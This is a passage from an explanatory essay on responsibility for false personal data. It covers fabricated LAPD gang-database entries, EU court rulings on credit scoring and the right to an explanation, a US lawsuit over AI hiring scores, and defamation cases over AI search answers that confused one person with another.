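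Shaw had faced up to 31 years and eight months in jail. He took a plea deal in which he accepted conviction without admitting guilt. Under the deal, he received two years' probation and 250 hours of community service and gave up his police certification. His lawyer had argued earlier that Shaw relied on other officers and sources when he described people as "self-admitted" members.

A judge went further for the three officers charged later and declared them factually innocent. An appeals court reversed that declaration in October 2023 because the officers had not dispelled all suspicion about their intentions, but it did not question the dismissal of the charges. According to MyNewsLA, the appeals court sympathized with the trial judge's complaint of "trickle-down responsibility", in which a few officers were prosecuted under a badly written policy while their superiors escaped similar scrutiny.

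The superiors had helped create the incentive to make false entries. The department treated interviews with gang members as one measure of an officer's productivity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD officer pleads no contest to falsely identifying people as gang members* (2024). The Metropolitan Division had about 4% of the force and produced more than 20% of the cards over 18 months. Stopping people was part of the unit's job, so its high share doesn't prove that the cards were false.

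### What a gang label was used for

Local, state, federal and tribal police use CalGang to identify and monitor suspects. An officer in another county who looks up a driver and finds a gang entry may reasonably treat the stop as more dangerous, and may fill in a new card that seems to confirm the existing entry.

Prosecutors used the cards too. After the charges, the district attorney told her staff to check any information from a card against other evidence, such as video. California law adds prison time to felonies committed for a gang's benefit, so a false admission could help lengthen a sentence.

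Courts dismissed 24 cases that the accused officers had worked on, according to KFI AM 640's *15 Cases Dismissed Following Charges Filed Against LAPD Officers* (2020), and prosecutors were reviewing hundreds more. A judge threw out nine felony convictions in one morning. One of the defendants had pleaded no contest to carrying a concealed gun. These dismissals don't show that a gang label caused each conviction, because an officer accused of falsifying cards is a poor witness whatever the charge.

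In July 2020 the police department permanently withdrew from CalGang after its own audit confirmed that officers had entered false data. The state then closed the department's entries to every user. These made up nearly a quarter of about 78,000 records, or up to 19,500, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Becerra Restricts Access to LAPD-Generated CalGang Records* (2020). The accusations against the first three officers involved 52 cards, less than 0.3% of that number. The state had to close the rest too because the audit had found much wider problems, and nobody could tell from an entry whether the admission behind it was real.

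The state initially kept the LAPD records, and a spokesman would not say why on the record, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California bars police from using LAPD records in gang database* (2020). Sean Garcia-Leys, a lawyer for people who had contested their listing, wanted the whole database shut down and thought most other departments probably had the same problems.

### How intent changes correction and responsibility

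Correction procedures depend on the record holder wanting the record to be accurate. When a person mistakenly recorded as dead brings a passport to the office, the clerk learns that the person is alive. The SSA already knew in April 2025 that the immigrants were alive, so showing a passport would not give it new information. If Schofield is right about the aim, the visit meant to correct the record was also the way to catch them.

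Asking the source to confirm the entry works no better. Equifax sent disputed debts back to the lender that had reported them, which can catch a lender's mistake, but an officer who has invented an admission will repeat it. The video, which the officer could not change, exposed the false entries on the Los Angeles cards. It helped only because the mother had received a letter and a supervisor was willing to watch.

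Users of the data can do even less about deliberate false entries. A careful lender could have seen that Sergio Ramirez's birth date did not match those of the men on the terrorist list, but the SSA's false death entries had the right names, Social Security numbers and birth dates. Whoever made or ordered a deliberate false entry therefore bears most of the responsibility for it, though users bear some once they have reason to doubt the data. After newspapers had reported the SSA's false entries, for example, a bank visited by a customer listed as dead should have asked for identification before freezing the account.

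Intent also changes the law that applies. In California, an officer commits a crime by filing a report he knows to be false, but not by misremembering a conversation. It is also a crime for anyone to prepare false evidence. In *Daniels v. Williams* (1986), in which a prisoner had slipped on a pillow that a deputy left on the stairs, the Supreme Court held that carelessness alone does not violate the constitutional guarantee of due process. But in *Devereaux v. Abbey* (2001), the federal appeals court that covers California recognised a clear due process right not to face criminal charges based on evidence that officials deliberately fabricated. People whom the police prosecuted based on a false card could therefore have a claim under Section 1983, the law that the Michigan claimants used. People who were only entered in the database would find it harder to bring a claim.

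The immigrants have a weaker legal case than the facts suggest. The Privacy Act requires federal agencies to keep accurate records, and a person can win damages for an intentional or wilful violation. Plaintiffs have usually struggled to prove intent or wilfulness, but Schofield's lawyers argue that the proof is strong in this case. However, the act protects only citizens and permanent residents, so most people on temporary parole probably can't use it, though most of those on the second list could have. The Constitution's due process guarantee covers immigrants, but the Supreme Court has made it very hard to win damages from individual federal officials. A court could have ordered the SSA to remove the entries, but the agency removed them itself in June 2025.

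Intent is hard to prove even with video, as the collapse of five of the six Los Angeles prosecutions suggests. In the SSA's case, the memos, the list and Dudek's role are on record, but nobody is known to have faced charges.

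## When the seller of a score answers for the decision

Responsibility is easier to avoid when a bad score comes from an honest mistake than when it comes from a deliberate false entry, which usually has an identifiable author. The company that sold the score can say that its customer made the decision, and the customer can say that it relied on the score. The scoring company and the letting agent could each have made these arguments about Mara Lind's flat. The EU's highest court has largely rejected the seller's argument in credit scoring. American courts are still deciding how far it protects companies whose software ranks job applicants.

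### A refused loan in Germany

A German lender refused a loan to a woman after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that scores consumers' creditworthiness. The woman, whom the court papers call OQ, asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries that she said were false. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores in general. Citing trade secrecy, it refused to disclose which facts it had used or how much each one counted. It added that it only sent information to its business partners, and that they made the decisions.

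OQ complained in 2018 to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which put a question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the court that interprets EU law for national judges. The CJEU answered in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment.

The question concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. That article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A computer had produced OQ's score without human involvement, but SCHUFA argued in effect that a score is not a decision.

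The CJEU feared that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, OQ would be unable to get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it had decided nothing. The lender might have to explain it but generally could not, because it did not know how the score was calculated. The lender might even have escaped the duty by having an employee look at the score before refusing the loan, since the decision would then arguably not have been fully automated.

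The CJEU therefore held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with the person. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is too low. An employee's signature on the refusal would not change SCHUFA's position, because the bank would still be relying on a computer-generated score.

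Under this test, the seller's duties depend on what its customers do. Suppose one bank refuses 98% of applicants with a certain score, and another refuses 55% because it also checks their payslips. The same score is a decision when SCHUFA sends it to the first bank, but probably not when it sends it to the second. The CJEU did not say how heavily a customer must rely on a score for it to count as a decision. SCHUFA could reasonably object that it can't see how each customer decides, but it could ask them or treat every score as a decision.

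### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR puts most of its duties on the "controller", the body that determines why and how personal data are processed. A credit agency and the bank that buys its score can each be a controller. Several of a controller's duties concern false data.

| Article | Duty or right |
|---|---|
| 5 | The controller must keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and be able to prove that it does |
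| 15 | People can get a copy of their data and, for automated decisions, "meaningful information about the logic involved" |
| 16 and 17 | People can have false data corrected and, in some circumstances, have data erased |
| 22 | A controller can make important decisions by fully automated means only under certain exceptions |
| 82 | People can claim compensation |

SCHUFA had to keep its data accurate and to correct false entries whether or not a score counted as a decision. The judgment added the right to an explanation and the restrictions in Article 22, which a controller has to obey even if nobody complains. An automated decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it and protects the people affected.

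A national law that authorises such scores must require measures to minimise errors and correct inaccurate data. It must also let people give their side, challenge the result and ask the controller for human intervention. OQ could then have shown her evidence to someone at SCHUFA instead of arguing with a lender that had never seen the disputed entries in context.

### Industry's objections and the German rules

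*To Score Is to Decide*, an article on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023), notes that the CJEU had never interpreted Article 22 before. In *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score*, the German law firm Noerr warned that the ruling put credit agencies' business models "under great strain" and might also affect companies that rely on the agencies. Mondaq's *Revisiting the CJEU's ruling on CRA scoring and data retention* points out that many of those companies are outside finance.

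The warning was reasonable, because SCHUFA's scores might have had no legal basis. The Wiesbaden court thought only Section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act could authorise them, and it doubted that Section 31 was sufficient. Section 31 regulates the use of a score but not its creation, which the CJEU had now classed as the decision. The CJEU left the point to the Wiesbaden court, but added that SCHUFA would be violating Article 22 without a valid national law.

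Despite its legal weakness, Section 31 contains a useful protection against false entries. A credit agency's score may take account of an unpaid debt only in certain cases, for example if a court has confirmed the debt or the debtor has acknowledged it. An undisputed debt may also count after two written reminders, the first at least four weeks earlier, and a warning that a credit agency might take it into account. Under this last rule, Lind would have heard about her supposed arrears before any score used them, and could have kept them out by disputing them. Someone who really owes the money can also dispute the debt, so lenders may not learn of some genuine debts until a court has ruled.

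In 2024, the German government proposed replacing Section 31 with a provision that covered the creation of scores as well as their use. Parliament did not pass it before the early election of February 2025.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The next dispute was about how much a seller has to explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she could not be relied on to pay. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that conclusion, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

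The information it gave her also didn't fit the refusal. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the score she received showed very good credit standing, while the profile behind the refusal apparently treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. Similarly, the credit report mailed to Sergio Ramirez left out the terrorist alert that the car dealer had seen.

The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of an automated decision. The controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The explanation must be brief and in plain language, however complicated the calculation is. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people could not understand either.

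The CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result. Suppose a customer, Eva Kern, needs 60 points for a phone contract and gets 52. The scoring company tells her how two changes to her file would have affected her score.

| Data used | Points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded: moved in three months ago, one unpaid bill | 52 | Refused |
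| Moved in six years ago, one unpaid bill | 62 | Accepted |
| Moved in three months ago, no unpaid bill | 58 | Refused |

Kern has lived at her address for six years, so she now knows which entry is false and that correcting it would get her the contract. She also knows that disputing the unpaid bill alone would not be enough. An explanation like this would have helped Glenn Rodríguez, the New York prisoner who could not show how much one wrong answer had raised his risk score.

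But such an explanation helps only if it mentions the incorrect fact. If the company had told Kern only about the unpaid bill, she might never have suspected that the moving date was wrong. The CJEU pointed out that a different part of Article 15 lets people check their data by entitling them to see everything the controller holds on them. Kern therefore needs the full list of facts to find the error and the explanation to learn whether it mattered.

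The right to see data also covers data that the controller generates itself. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent the phone operator a different profile from the one it showed CK, she was entitled to see the one the operator received, and the company would have to explain why the two results differed. Without this rule, a scoring company could answer a request for information with a harmless version of the score.

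### How the court weighs trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it did not have to tell CK any more because of a trade secret. Explaining a score can also reveal other people's data. The expert appointed by the Vienna administrative court wanted the company to disclose its formula and a list of scores calculated in the six months before and after CK's, to check whether the company had told the truth.

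The CJEU requires a company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data to give the information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. The authority's staff have a duty of secrecy, so the company takes little risk by showing them the formula.

Austrian law had excluded access as a rule wherever it would compromise a business secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR does not let a country rule out access in advance. A European authority could not refuse access, as Telangana did with the code of its welfare-matching system, without weighing the interests on both sides.

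These rights can take so long to enforce that few people would pursue them over a contract worth €120 a year, as CK did. An Austrian federal court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not explaining the score properly. That ruling became final, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had done enough, although it had supplied nothing more. CK had to sue again, and when the CJEU answered, more than five years after the first ruling, the case still had to go back to Vienna.

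### Job applicants against Eightfold

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so two job applicants are trying to use the FCRA, the 1970 law that governs credit bureaus. On 20 January 2026 Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, a Californian company whose customers include Bayer, Chevron and Microsoft, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). They argue that Eightfold's scores are consumer reports under the FCRA.

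Kistler has a degree in computer science and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied online for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal, through links that contained Eightfold's web address. She didn't get an interview or an offer. In *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, Kistler and Bhaumik (2026) describe how they believe Eightfold's software assessed such applications.

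The software gives each applicant for a job a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, in half-point steps. A language model first compares the job description with the applicant's CV to identify similar work, even where the job titles differ. The software then assesses factors such as the overlap in skills, the applicant's career path and likely future job titles, and their resemblance to people who have done the job well. Finally, it combines these assessments into a prediction of success, using a formula learned from tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes. Recruiters can sort applicants by score, and the complaint alleges that they often discard the lowest-ranked without reading their applications.

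The program might, for example, attach another person's job history to an applicant, or misread the dates on a CV and record a three-year gap that didn't exist. The applicant would learn only that the employer had chosen somebody else. Kistler doesn't know whether anything in her profile was false, because nobody gave her a copy.

If the scores are consumer reports, employers would have to notify applicants in a separate document before getting one, and obtain their permission. Before rejecting someone because of the score, the employer would have to send them a copy and a summary of their rights. Eightfold would have to get employers to certify that they were following these rules. Like Equifax, it would also have to show applicants their files and investigate disputes. Kistler says she received no such notice and could not have opted out without weakening her application.

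### Whether a match score is a consumer report

The FCRA's definitions are broad. A consumer report is any communication by a consumer reporting agency about someone's character, reputation, "personal characteristics" or similar matters that serves as a factor in deciding on credit, insurance or employment. An agency is a body that, for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers to supply such reports to others. A score that predicts someone's success in a job fits the first definition quite well, and most of the argument is about whether the score's seller fits the second.

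Eightfold says it is a software company. In its motion to dismiss the case, it argued that employers build its product into their own systems for internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). In July it added that it doesn't compile dossiers on applicants from outside sources or sell reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). The company earlier told the press that it does "not scrape social media and the like", as the law firm Fisher Phillips notes in *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*.

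The applicants say Eightfold's own privacy policy lists LinkedIn and two websites for programmers, GitHub and Stack Overflow, as sources for candidate profiles. They also say the policy lets Eightfold keep an applicant's data and use it to assess that person for other jobs. Both sides could be partly right if, for example, Eightfold gets data from these sites under a licence or through links that applicants provide, without scraping.

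Jon Polenberg, a Florida lawyer who represents businesses, defends Eightfold's position in *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026). He wants courts to ask who gathered and analysed the information, who delivered a report to whom, and who controlled the system. In his view, the software responds only when an employer or applicant activates it, so its developer does not choose whom to assess and should not answer for the result. He thinks legislatures should fill any gaps in the old law.

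His point about activation would also exempt credit bureaus, which usually produce a report only when a lender asks for one and don't choose the borrower either. His question about who gathered the information is better. If an employer stores CVs in a program and the seller never touches them, the seller is no more a reporting agency than a maker of spreadsheet software is. If the seller keeps its own profiles of applicants and adds to them from outside, it looks much more like TransUnion. The court will therefore need to know where Eightfold's data come from, which is hard to establish from a complaint and a privacy policy.

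Eightfold moved the case from a California state court to a federal one, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on the motion to dismiss on 4 August 2026. She had not ruled by early September, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). One question before her is whether the case falls under an exemption for information that comes solely from a company's own dealings with the consumer. At this stage a judge generally assumes that the alleged facts are true, so letting the case continue would not establish that the scores were wrong or that Eightfold broke the law.

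The move to federal court could also bring up the ruling in Ramirez's case, which requires a concrete harm for standing. Kistler can say that employers received her score, but she can't yet say that it was false. If the judge found that Kistler lacked standing, the judge would usually send the case back to state court rather than dismiss it.

### The guidance that the regulator withdrew

For a short time, guidance from the CFPB, the federal regulator, would have supported the applicants. The guidance, published in 2024, covered background dossiers and algorithmic scores for workers. Kistler and Bhaumik quote two passages on when the developer of such a score could count as a reporting agency. It could if it collected consumer data to train the algorithm that produces the scores, or if it generated the scores with data from sources other than the employer receiving them, such as public records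 or its other customers.

The second passage applies better to false personal data. If Eightfold took a job history from another employer's files or a public website, an applicant could find a mistake in it and have it corrected. The training data mostly describe other people, so Kistler would have no entry about herself to dispute. The FCRA's correction procedure was not designed for that problem. A court could also accept the second passage and reject the first. Eightfold's liability would then depend on what it adds to each profile, not on how it trained its model.

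The second passage also weakens one of Eightfold's replies. Epstein Becker Green quotes the company as saying that its platform uses data "intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers". Under the guidance, data from one customer would still have counted if the score went to another.

The CFPB withdrew the guidance in 2025, under the Trump administration, the technology site Built In reports. The applicants can no longer rely on it as an official interpretation, and the withdrawal suggests that the CFPB is unlikely to pursue such cases. The withdrawal did not change the FCRA, and applicants can still sue under it. Judge Gonzalez Rogers has to interpret the law herself, whether or not the guidance is in force.

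### The vendor as the employer's agent

Another American case offers a different reason for holding the seller responsible. In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023, job applicants claim that screening software from Workday, a large supplier of personnel systems, discriminated against them because of race, age and disability. Workday argued that it only supplied the software.

The judge agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she accepted in 2024 that it could be the employers' agent, acting on their behalf. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that employers had plausibly delegated to Workday the traditional job of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. The judge relied heavily on how much of the decision the software made.

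The more a customer leaves to the software, the harder it is for the seller to argue, as sellers usually do, that the customer decides. The CJEU's test in the SCHUFA case is similar, since it also depends on how much the user relies on the score. A seller is less likely to be an agent if its program only applies an employer's own rule, such as rejecting drivers without a licence.

An employer is still responsible when the seller acts as its agent, and Epstein Becker Green warns that both can be liable. Sellers often try to pass the risk back to their customers by contract. The law firm Jones Walker describes the result as a squeeze in which "courts treat AI vendors as agents; contracts treat customers as guarantors". In the Workday case, the parties were still exchanging evidence in the summer of 2026, and no court has found that the company's software discriminated.

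The agency theory would also do little for most people with false data in their profiles. It extends discrimination law to the seller, so the applicant still has to show discrimination. If an employer rejected an applicant because the software had given her a stranger's job history, she would usually have no such claim unless the mistake was connected with her age, race or another protected characteristic. She would need a law about accuracy, such as the FCRA, and her case would depend on whether a court found that the software company had issued a report about her.

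## AI answers that confuse one person with another

Applicants can ask to see the profiles used to produce Eightfold's match scores, but an AI-generated answer about a person may not be based on any such file. In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community in Nova Scotia, cancelled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac because a Google summary wrongly described him as a sex offender. The summary had attributed to him the convictions of another man with the same surname.

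### How a model answers a question about a person

A language model writes by repeatedly estimating which word, or part of a word, is likely to come next, based on patterns learned from a huge collection of text. It has no separate record for each person, only a tendency to produce certain words after a name. When thousands of texts repeat the same facts about a famous person, the model tends to reproduce them. When the collection contains little about someone, the model may fill in details that usually appear in that kind of text, and a false answer reads as smoothly as a true one.

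For an AI search summary, such as Google's AI Overview, a search engine finds pages that seem relevant, and the model writes a short answer from them, usually with links. The pages supply recent facts, but some may be about a different person with a similar name. Articles rarely give an identity number or a full birth date, so the model has to rely on context to tell the two people apart. In effect it is matching records, as Telangana's welfare system did, but without a similarity score that anyone could inspect.

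Suppose someone asks an AI about Nora Quill, an invented piano teacher in Leeds, and the answer includes a false claim that she was convicted of theft. The error could have happened in three ways.

| Error | What the web pages contain | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| False source | A newspaper wrongly reports that the piano teacher stole money | The newspaper, and then the provider |
| Wrong combination | One page advertises her lessons, and another truthfully reports the conviction of a Nora Quill in Bristol | The provider |
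| Invention | Nothing about a theft by anyone of that name | The provider |

If the model has wrongly combined two accurate pages, neither publisher has an error to correct. Quill could still ask the Bristol newspaper to add the thief's age, which might help the model distinguish her from the thief.

### The cancelled concert in Nova Scotia

MacIsaac had offered to headline a concert on 19 December to support the Sipekne'katik First Nation in a dispute with the provincial government over Indigenous rights. Some community members complained after seeing AI Overviews about him. According to National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026), the overviews falsely suggested that a court had sentenced him for "sexual assault and internet luring" and put him on a sex offender registry for 20 years. The First Nation's band council confronted him with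 the summary and called off the concert.

MacIsaac later learned that the content came from online articles about a man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name (The Canadian Press, *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender*, 2025). Godin's *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation* reports that the other man was from Newfoundland. Nobody has suggested that the articles were wrong about that man, so the error was probably in connecting them to MacIsaac. Even the software that linked Sergio Ramirez to a terrorist list required both the first name and surname to match.

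By the time the press reported the story, the false statements no longer appeared. A Google spokesperson said that when the company's features "misinterpret web content or miss some context", it uses those examples to improve its systems. MacIsaac told The Canadian Press that December that Google had apologised. In his later court claim, quoted in rdnewsNOW's *Alleged defamation* (2026), he says that Google never contacted him, apologised or made a full retraction. He may at first have mistaken the company's press statement for an apology.

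In May 2026, after the correction, the National Post found that AI Overviews about MacIsaac mentioned the earlier errors, and that a search for the Newfoundland man's offences produced a warning about the confusion with the musician. Both were accurate, but people who looked up MacIsaac still read about sex offences. He said he had felt afraid on stage a few days after the discovery and did not know how long the label would follow him.

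He sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 for C$1.5 million. He argued that Google had published the false statements itself and had designed a defective product, since it knew or ought to have known that an overview could be untrue. He also argued that a false accusation by a human spokesperson would justify heavy damages, and that Google should not owe less just because its software made the accusation.

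MacIsaac dropped his defamation case against Google on 29 July 2026, before any court had tested his claims. *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Ridder, 2026) reports that the notice gives no reason and that neither side answered questions. He may have settled, run short of money or doubted his chances.

Canadian law on the main question therefore remains unclear. In 2011 the Supreme Court of Canada held that merely linking to a defamatory page does not count as publishing it. Howard Winkler, a defamation lawyer who was not involved in the case, told the National Post that the 2011 ruling would probably not protect Google, because an overview is the company's own summary. Earlier in 2026 Quebec's appeal court ordered Google to pay a businessman C$1.5 million over an ordinary search link. Google had kept showing a link to a page that falsely said he had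 been convicted of child molestation, even after he proved he had not. That decision relied on Quebec's Civil Code, so it may have little influence in other provinces.

### Why Mark Walters lost

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a case in the US state of Georgia, ChatGPT invented an accusation against Mark Walters, a radio host. In May 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against a state attorney general. ChatGPT instead described a case in which the group's founder accused Walters of embezzling the group's money while he was its treasurer. Walters had never been its treasurer, and the case did not exist. ChatGPT also produced what looked like the full text of the complaint, according to Walters's *Plaintiff’s Brief in Opposition to Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025).

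Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, quickly became suspicious and within 90 minutes knew that the accusation was false. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial. She gave three independent reasons, as Tedone (2026) explains in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*. The law professor Eric Goldman quotes the decision at length in his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*.

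| Reason | What it depended on |
|---|---|
| The answer did not state "actual facts" | OpenAI's warnings; Riehl's experience of fictional answers; a lawsuit too recent for ChatGPT's data; Riehl's disbelief |
| Walters did not prove fault | No evidence that OpenAI had been careless, or that it had known of the falsehood or recklessly ignored the risk |
| Walters could not recover damages | His admission that he had lost nothing; no request for a retraction, which he needed for punitive damages |

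OpenAI's warnings helped to show that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have checked the answer, and they were also evidence that the company had taken care. But Cason did not have to decide whether a warning would be enough if the reader knew little about chatbots and believed the answer.

Walters tried to use OpenAI's warnings against it. His brief compared the company to a neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not". He argued that the more often OpenAI warned of false answers, the more clearly it knew it was spreading them. The ABA Journal quotes his lawyer's argument that a prudent man would not release a system that "makes up random false statements about others".

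Cason replied that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes. Otherwise OpenAI would be liable for every false answer, however careful it had been, and could hardly offer ChatGPT. This argument works well for the first mistake about a person, but is much weaker once that person has told the company exactly what is false.

Her finding on care also rested partly on Walters's failure to offer evidence against OpenAI's expert, who testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. Goldman, though he thought the lawsuit was terrible, points out that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry's standard and will probably always meet it. A claimant might get further with an expert who could name a cheap precaution that OpenAI had skipped.

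MacIsaac's case would have looked quite different because people in Sipekne'katik believed the overview, and he lost a concert as a result. Unlike American law, Canadian law also doesn't require public figures to prove that a publisher knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

### Disclaimers in the courts in 2026

Google has since relied on its own warnings in at least two American cases. One concerns James Keene, whose time as an undercover informant in prison inspired the television series *Black Bird*. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Keene alleges AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for the murder of three women and credited part of this to Wikipedia, which contained no such claim. The series is about Keene befriending a suspected serial killer who is serving life, so the model may have attributed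 that man's sentence to Keene. A model can easily confuse two people who often appear in the same article, even when their names are nothing alike.

Google argued in January that its disclaimers meant ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews conveyed facts, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). In September a federal judge in Illinois allowed part of Keene's case to proceed.

In Delaware, the activist and film-maker Robby Starbuck is suing over 22 statements by Google's AI products between August and October 2025. They included claims about a criminal record, rape accusations and the abuse of an ex-wife who does not exist. Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). Google cited Walters's defeat, but the judge pointed out that the Georgia court ruled only after both sides had gathered evidence of what Riehl saw and knew. Adams could not yet tell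 how prominent Google's warnings were or who had read them. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement.

Some of Starbuck's evidence is poor. He relies on output from a Google AI product stating that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 people. Google objected that he was asking the court to trust a system he accused of constant falsehoods. The objection is strong, because a model that can make up a conviction can also make up a number of readers. Adams let the allegation stand because at this stage a claim in Delaware only has to be possible. Starbuck also says that two people approached him in person about false answers they had seen, which would be much better evidence if he can find them again. Google did not dispute, for the purposes of the motion, that an AI answer can be defamatory, so the ruling did not decide that question.

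A regional court in Munich rejected the disclaimer argument more directly on 28 May 2026. Two German publishers had sued Google over its AI Overviews. When users searched for a publisher's name with the German word for a scam, the overviews began with "Yes" and tied the publisher to companies suspected of fraud. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports the court's reasoning that none of the linked pages connected the publishers to those companies, and that the first, a law firm's article, did not mention the publishers at all. The model had apparently taken real complaints about other businesses and invented the connection.

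German courts had long treated search engines as intermediaries that have to act only after someone reports an obvious violation. The Munich judges held that an overview is Google's own statement because it has its own wording and structure and, above all, because it contained claims found in no source. The linked websites had never made those claims, so if Google were not responsible for them, nobody would be.

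Google said that informed users know not to trust AI answers blindly and can follow the links. The court replied that the overview was complete in itself and gave readers no reason to look further. It added that the feature would lose much of its usefulness if everyone had to check every link.

The publishers did not win on every statement they challenged. They failed to prove that one about a debt collection agency was false, and another was not in the overviews. The injunction is preliminary, and Google has said it will appeal, according to Security Management. The company told reporters that overviews "are designed to reflect the information that exists on the web". This describes the aim fairly, but in the Munich case the disputed connection did not exist on the web.

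### What a warning can do for the person harmed

OpenAI argued in the Walters case that there was "near universal consensus" that responsible users check AI output before using or sharing it, as MediaPost's *OpenAI Must Face Libel Suit Over Chatbot Fabrication, Judge Rules* reports. It is reasonable to expect this of a journalist, but less realistic to expect it of somebody who searches for a musician's name and reads a two-sentence AI answer above the results.

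A general warning also doesn't tell users which answers to doubt. Suppose one answer in 1,000 about a named person contains a serious false accusation. A user who followed the warning would have to check 999 sound answers for each bad one, and most people would soon stop checking. A warning attached only to accusations of crime would be more useful, because it would appear less often and where a mistake does the most harm. MacIsaac made a similar complaint to the National Post, saying that "small disclaimers" aren't what people see when they type in a name.

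The user can at least decide how much to trust the product. The person described has made no such choice.

Relying on warnings is most defensible when the provider does not know that a particular answer is wrong. Starbuck says he first alerted Google publicly in December 2023, and that its legal department received two notices before the first of the 22 statements. Keene alleges that false overviews about him continued until at least late September 2026, long after he had complained. Neither man has proved his claims. If they do, Google will not be able to say, as OpenAI could about Walters, that nobody there had any way of knowing the answers were false.

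### Why corrections are difficult

A language model has no field that its provider can change to correct an error, as a clerk can in a bank's record. The provider can instead block answers about a name, filter out a particular claim, steer the search towards better pages or train the model again. Blocking a name is quick, but it also hides true information and affects everyone who shares the name.

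The Munich publishers had trouble even reporting the problem. Their lawyer sent Google a letter and an email on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it could not process the email and referred the lawyer to an online form, which the lawyer used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. Google told the court that an update had since removed the statements. The judges granted the injunction anyway, because nobody could reliably rule out that the system would generate them again. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each repetition.

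People can also challenge false AI answers about themselves under European data protection law. In 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. The answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, so anyone who knew him would have recognised him. The Austrian privacy organisation noyb complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025, arguing that OpenAI had broken the GDPR's accuracy rule.

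By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer gave that answer about Holmen. Noyb argued that the false information might still be inside the model. The answer Holmen saw was plainly about him, even if OpenAI could reply that a model's tendency to produce certain words is not a stored fact about anybody. There is no known decision on the complaint. Unlike Walters, Holmen would not need to show that a reader believed the answer, because the duty of accuracy applies either way.

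Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025. The company says that an AI Overview stated that the state's attorney general was suing it over its sales practices, when he had sued other solar companies, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. If it can prove that, it will have evidence that Walters lacked, showing that people believed the false statement and that the company lost business because of it. There is no known judgment in this case either.

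### What the concert's organiser owed MacIsaac

The council in Sipekne'katik had good reason to take the accusation seriously, since families might have brought children to the concert. It had only days to decide, and could reasonably have put the event on hold while it checked. But someone could have checked quickly by opening the linked articles and comparing the offender's first name, age and home province with those of a musician who has been famous in Nova Scotia since the 1990s.

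The council showed MacIsaac the evidence, which many users of bad data in the earlier cases did not do. Mara Lind's letting agent, for example, did not show her the evidence. MacIsaac could identify the mistake within days because he knew what he was accused of, but he would have kept the concert if the council had asked him before cancelling it.

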